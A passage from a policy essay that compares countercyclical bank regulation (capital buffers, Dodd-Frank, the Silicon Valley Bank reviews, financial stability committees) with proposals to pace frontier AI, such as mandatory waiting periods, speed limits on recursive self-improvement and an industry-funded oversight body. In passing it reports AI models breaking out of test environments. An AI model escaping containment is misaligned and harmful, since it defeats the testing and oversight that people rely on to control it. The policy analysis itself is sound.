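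Audits are the most convincing of these answers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor may be reluctant to upset the developer that chooses and pays it, so Mehta also wants regulators to employ enough AI experts to check developers' claims themselves.

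### A waiting period and a limit on growth

A simpler rule would need less measurement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, sets out principles for a law, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

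The proposed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait has an unusual advantage, which is that it slows fast development more than slow development. If a developer could not start on the next model until the wait ended, then:

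slowdown = wait ÷ (time to build a model + wait)

| Time to build a model | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 4% | 20% |
| 180 days | 7% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 75% |

The rule becomes more restrictive as AI speeds up research, without anyone having to calculate an index. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations of models a year, however quickly it could build them. Research would slow by less than this limit suggests, because employees could keep working with older models during the wait. Inspectors would need access to the company's records to establish when a model was ready and whether anyone had used it for research, though this is easier than measuring the pace of progress. Amodei's principles also include evaluators embedded in each company.

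The rule depends on what "much stronger" means. A developer could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would trigger the wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting total improvement since the last wait, but inspectors would then have to measure capability after all.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A wait that applied to all developers could protect Anthropic's lead. But the developer that relies most on AI for its research would lose the most from it, and that could well be Anthropic.

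The SAFE AI Act draft would give the government more direct control by letting CAISI make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. Mehta's scheme would let a developer move quickly if it took enough care, but under the draft CAISI could limit the speed itself. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

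Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than limits on capability. But if METR is right that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a limit on computing power alone could miss much of it.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's sponsors point to models that have already broken out of test environments. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept up the pace in METR's main estimate, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in almost three years at its earlier rate.

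## Can a stabilising rule survive the politics of a boom?

Capital buffers, waiting periods and speed limits work only if officials keep them in force through years when nothing goes wrong. McDonnell looks for procedures that could help officials do this, shares Coffee's doubts about sunset clauses, and prefers a compulsory review.

### Five devices and their records

| Device | Phase it restrains | How it can fail |
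|---|---|---|
| Independent agencies | Mainly the boom | Officials share the general optimism, or politicians take the independence away |
| Compulsory studies | The aftermath of a crisis | Nobody wants new rules by the time the study appears |
| Official "contrarians" | Both | The agency ignores them |
| Court review | Both | Judges strike down good rules |
| Automatic triggers | Mainly the boom | Nobody finds a reliable measure, or banks learn to game it |

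Independence has worked best in monetary policy, where central banks have to raise interest rates during expansions. The Federal Reserve has done less well at countercyclical regulation, partly because it seems to regard regulation as less central to its job. Politicians also tend to reduce independence after a crisis, when they want regulators to answer to them. The Dodd-Frank Act made the Treasury secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, chair of the new Financial Stability Oversight Council, which coordinates the financial regulators. But the act gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a budget that Congress doesn't control. Republican senators then vowed to block any director until Congress reduced the bureau's independence, and it had no confirmed director until July 2013.

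Studies give regulators time to find out what went wrong before they write rules. By one count, Dodd-Frank ordered 67 studies and 22 periodic reports. A study has to last long enough for people to learn something, but not so long that the public loses interest. McDonnell hoped that reports to Congress would sometimes revive that interest, but in 2013 it was too early to tell whether they would.

A contrarian is an office attached to an agency, with the power to criticise the agency's decisions but not to make rules. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, inside the American tax authority, is one example. Industry has less reason to put pressure on an office that writes no rules, but the agency also has less reason to listen to it. Dodd-Frank created several such bodies, including the Office of Financial Research. McDonnell was disappointed that its first advisory committee consisted entirely of economists,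 many of them close to the industry. Brooksley Born lost the argument over derivatives even though she ran an agency with real powers, so an adviser with none would probably do worse.

American courts can strike down a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious", whether it tightens the rules or loosens them. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule on this ground that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. McDonnell thinks the decision was rather arbitrary, though someone who shares Romano's view of crisis laws might welcome it. Courts also find it much easier to review a new rule than a failure to act, so they could do little about a regulator that leaves a buffer at zero.

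Automatic triggers avoid that problem, but McDonnell points out that if bubbles were easy to spot, most of them would not happen. Officials can also weaken an automatic trigger, as they did in Spain when they revised the dynamic provisions three years before the crash.

### Who decides whether to raise the buffer

After the 2008 crisis, many governments set up committees of central bankers, regulators and finance officials to watch over the whole financial system. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) tests whether the design of these committees affected use of the countercyclical buffer. Of the 58 countries in the sample, 12 had such a committee before the crisis and 47 had one by 2017. Fourteen countries used the buffer between 2015 and May 2019.

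Edge and Liang looked at four features of a strong committee: a basis in law, a named chair, a voting procedure, and the power either to act directly or to make other agencies comply or explain why they won't. Only 13 of the 47 committees were relatively strong. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as countries with the weakest, and their decisions responded more to credit growth. Committees with fewer member agencies also did better, probably because they found it easier to agree.

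Who held the power to set the buffer mattered even more. The probability of using it was about 45% to 50% when the committee or the finance ministry could set it, or when the committee had a formal advisory role. That was three times as high as when the existing bank regulator decided.

The results held when Edge and Liang adjusted for the severity of each country's bank losses, since countries that suffered badly in 2008 might have been keener both to build strong committees and to use the buffer. They found no such effect on the extra capital that the largest banks must hold, which the Basel rules largely prescribe. Committee design therefore seems to matter most where officials have discretion. Still, 14 countries is a small number, and Edge and Liang don't assess whether they were right to use the buffer.

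The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), adds that credit growth substantially affected the likelihood of a buffer increase, while the credit-to-GDP gap had no significant effect. Authorities seem to have paid more attention to credit growth than to the gap, which was the guide the Basel Committee gave them.

McDonnell would have preferred the head of the Federal Reserve to chair the American council, to keep politicians at a distance, but these findings show that the buffer was used more where a finance ministry had a say. Brookings' *Stronger financial stability governance leads to greater use of the countercyclical capital* suggests a reason. Giving the decision to a new body means creating a process for assessing risk and making someone answerable for the result. A bank regulator deciding alone is less clearly to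 blame if it does nothing. American bank regulators control their country's buffer and have never raised it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, below the $250 billion threshold Congress set in 2018 for Dodd-Frank's stricter rules. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw once they realised how large the losses were.

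The Federal Reserve published its own review that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 law and a less assertive approach to supervision had made supervisors less effective.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another review from an outside firm. Its first findings, in September 2026, blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. A second report, on November 30, found that supervisors had known about serious weaknesses for months and had done a great deal of work without fixing the interest-rate risk, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. It also found that the problems were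 not limited to particular officials or policies. The final report is due in early 2027.

Bowman said the early findings on SVB supported her plans for changing supervision (Campbell, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, 2026). She is also leading the effort to loosen capital rules, and observers were not sure the Fed's SVB probe would be apolitical, as pledged (Campbell, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, 2026). Barr had a stake too, since he wanted higher capital requirements.

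The two accounts agree that supervisors saw the problem and didn't make the bank fix it, but they disagree about why. Deregulation may itself make supervisors hesitant, which is why Dagher counts softer enforcement as loosening. The relief probably contributed to the bank's failure in this way. It is less clear that the old threshold would have saved the bank. Silicon Valley Bank had not yet faced a Federal Reserve stress test, but the tests of those years mostly used scenarios with falling interest rates, so they could have missed the danger.

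### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

Four months after the failure, regulators proposed the large increase in capital requirements that they later abandoned. By late 2025 they were loosening the rules.

Regulators began with the leverage ratio. The largest banks had to hold a buffer of 2% above the 3% minimum. The new rule set the buffer at half of each bank's surcharge for systemic importance, so a bank with a 2% surcharge now has a buffer of 1% (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) explains that the old rule discouraged safe business, such as dealing in government bonds. The concern is reasonable, but the ratio is also the backstop for risk weights, and regulators lowered it shortly before proposing new weights.

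In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average stress-test results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3% to 5% of its risk-weighted assets and stays there, its capital requirement rises by one percentage point in the first year and another in the second. Averaging makes requirements steadier but delays any tightening in a boom. Opening up the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but it may also help banks choose assets whose risks the models understate.

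The investment writer Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Federal Reserve has scheduled a vote on the final risk-weight and surcharge rules for December 10. Regulators estimated that the proposed version would cut capital requirements by 4.3% for the subsidiaries of mid-sized banking groups and by 7.1% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's failure helps to justify one tightening in the package, which from 2027 would gradually require mid-sized groups to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds against their capital. Gayed also reports that the regulator of national banks is cutting the fees that fund its supervision by 25% for 2027. In Dagher's historical cases, too, supervisors often lost funding or staff during booms.

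The Federal Reserve's legal independence did not prevent any of this, because the president nominates its leaders. The loosening followed an election, so party politics may have contributed as much as the mood of a boom. The loosening is also only partial, and American requirements will remain well above their 2007 levels.

The Federal Reserve is considering a way to adjust the dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). This would make some loosening automatic, and if the adjustments matched inflation, they could remove an excuse for larger changes. Inflation alone would have raised Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold to about $58 billion by 2018, when Congress raised it to $250 billion.

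Rules for financial companies other than banks have moved back and forth even faster. Dodd-Frank lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the whole system. The council tightened its guidance on using this power in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026, though the legal power itself did not change. Mehta takes this as a sign that even mature arrangements follow political cycles. The episode supports McDonnell's worry about political control because a cabinet member chairs the council, although Edge and Liang found that finance ministries can make action more likely.

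### Giving an AI rule a firmer base

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, while repealing a statute means overcoming the obstacles in Congress that Romano describes. An order is therefore quicker to correct if it proves mistaken, but a company that expects a new president to revoke it has little reason to spend money on complying.

A statute mainly protects what it spells out, as Dodd-Frank's failed bonus rules showed. An AI law that only allowed an agency to restrict dangerous models might therefore achieve little. Edge and Liang's results suggest that the law should also say who decides, how they vote and when they must explain a decision not to act. CAISI would do badly on these measures, since it can't make developers give it information.

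Another proposal would leave much of the work to the industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The brokers pay for it, and the government's securities regulator supervises it. Kahn and Forlini report that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested something like it, with voluntary participation until the safety assessments had proved reliable. He did not call for mandatory safety protocols.

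Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues for a stronger version. The body would set requirements for all developers, such as expert testing before release, to address their collective action problem. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Developers would lend staff to help write the audit rules. Industry fees would let the body pay salaries that government can't match, and would protect it from budget cuts in a boom.

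The obvious fear is that members could capture the process by writing lenient rules, or rules too expensive for new competitors to meet. The proposal responds that any regulatory system faces this problem, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal public process would be an improvement.

FINRA has thousands of members with different interests, while a frontier AI body would have only a few. In a competitive boom, all of them would want to move quickly, especially if foreign rivals were outside the system. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules when it finds them inadequate. An AI body would need a supervisor with the same power, and that power is hard to create without a statute.

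### When half a rule is worse than none

A rule attacked during a boom often survives in a weaker form. Two studies suggest that a weakened rule can be worse than either the full rule or no rule.

*Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) examined 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the probability of a financial crisis rose as regulation went from light to moderate and fell as it went from moderate to strict. Good institutions, such as reliable courts, reduced the probability at any given level of regulation.

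Their explanation is that strict rules keep banks out of risky assets, while very light rules let banks spread their money across many kinds. Moderate rules let banks take risks but leave few ways to spread them. The invented figures below illustrate this for a bank with 100 in assets, assuming each risky sector typically gains or loses 20% a year.

| Rules | Risky assets | Sectors | Typical gain or loss if sectors move independently | If all sectors move together |
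|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate | 50 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Light | 100 | 20 | 4.5 | 20 |

The last column shows the weakness in the argument. Light rules look safe only while the sectors move independently, but in a severe crisis the sectors tend to fall together.

The measure of regulation is also crude. Marchionne and colleagues take the financial freedom score that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives each country and subtract it from 100. The score reflects government involvement in finance generally, so a country in the middle could have strict or weak capital requirements. Many of these countries may also be partway through deregulating, as Sweden was in the late 1980s, and the danger may come from the change rather than the level of regulation. The mechanism has no clear counterpart in AI either, since a developer doesn't become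 safer by building more kinds of risky model.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a different method to reach a similar conclusion about AI. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and invests in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that serves hospitals, then improves the system and sells it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the finished product or for both.

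A simplified version with safety alone shows how a weak rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of its effort.

| Rule | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
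| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 1, with 0.5 from the developer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, safety reaches 0.5. Once the law requires 0.4, the developer knows the specialist will have to reach that level anyway, so it stops investing and safety falls. The strong rule on both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. Each company would like the other to do more, and under the rule each can be sure that the other will.

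Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in a broad class of such games, but only when the minimum safety level they require is no higher than the market would have produced without them. A law that required only current practice would meet that condition. A rule can backfire if it covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not if it covers only the developer.

The model leaves out rival developers and harm to outsiders, and it treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglects. A hospital supplier can add checks on medical advice, but it can't do much about an AI model that can break out of a test environment. A developer may also keep investing in safety for reasons the model omits, such as fear of a government order like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June.

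Even so, one compromise in the model could look attractive in a boom. It would put light duties on the many businesses that adapt AI and spare the few developers that lobby hardest. The EU did nearly the opposite in 2026 by postponing its duties for high-risk uses and leaving those for general-purpose models in force.
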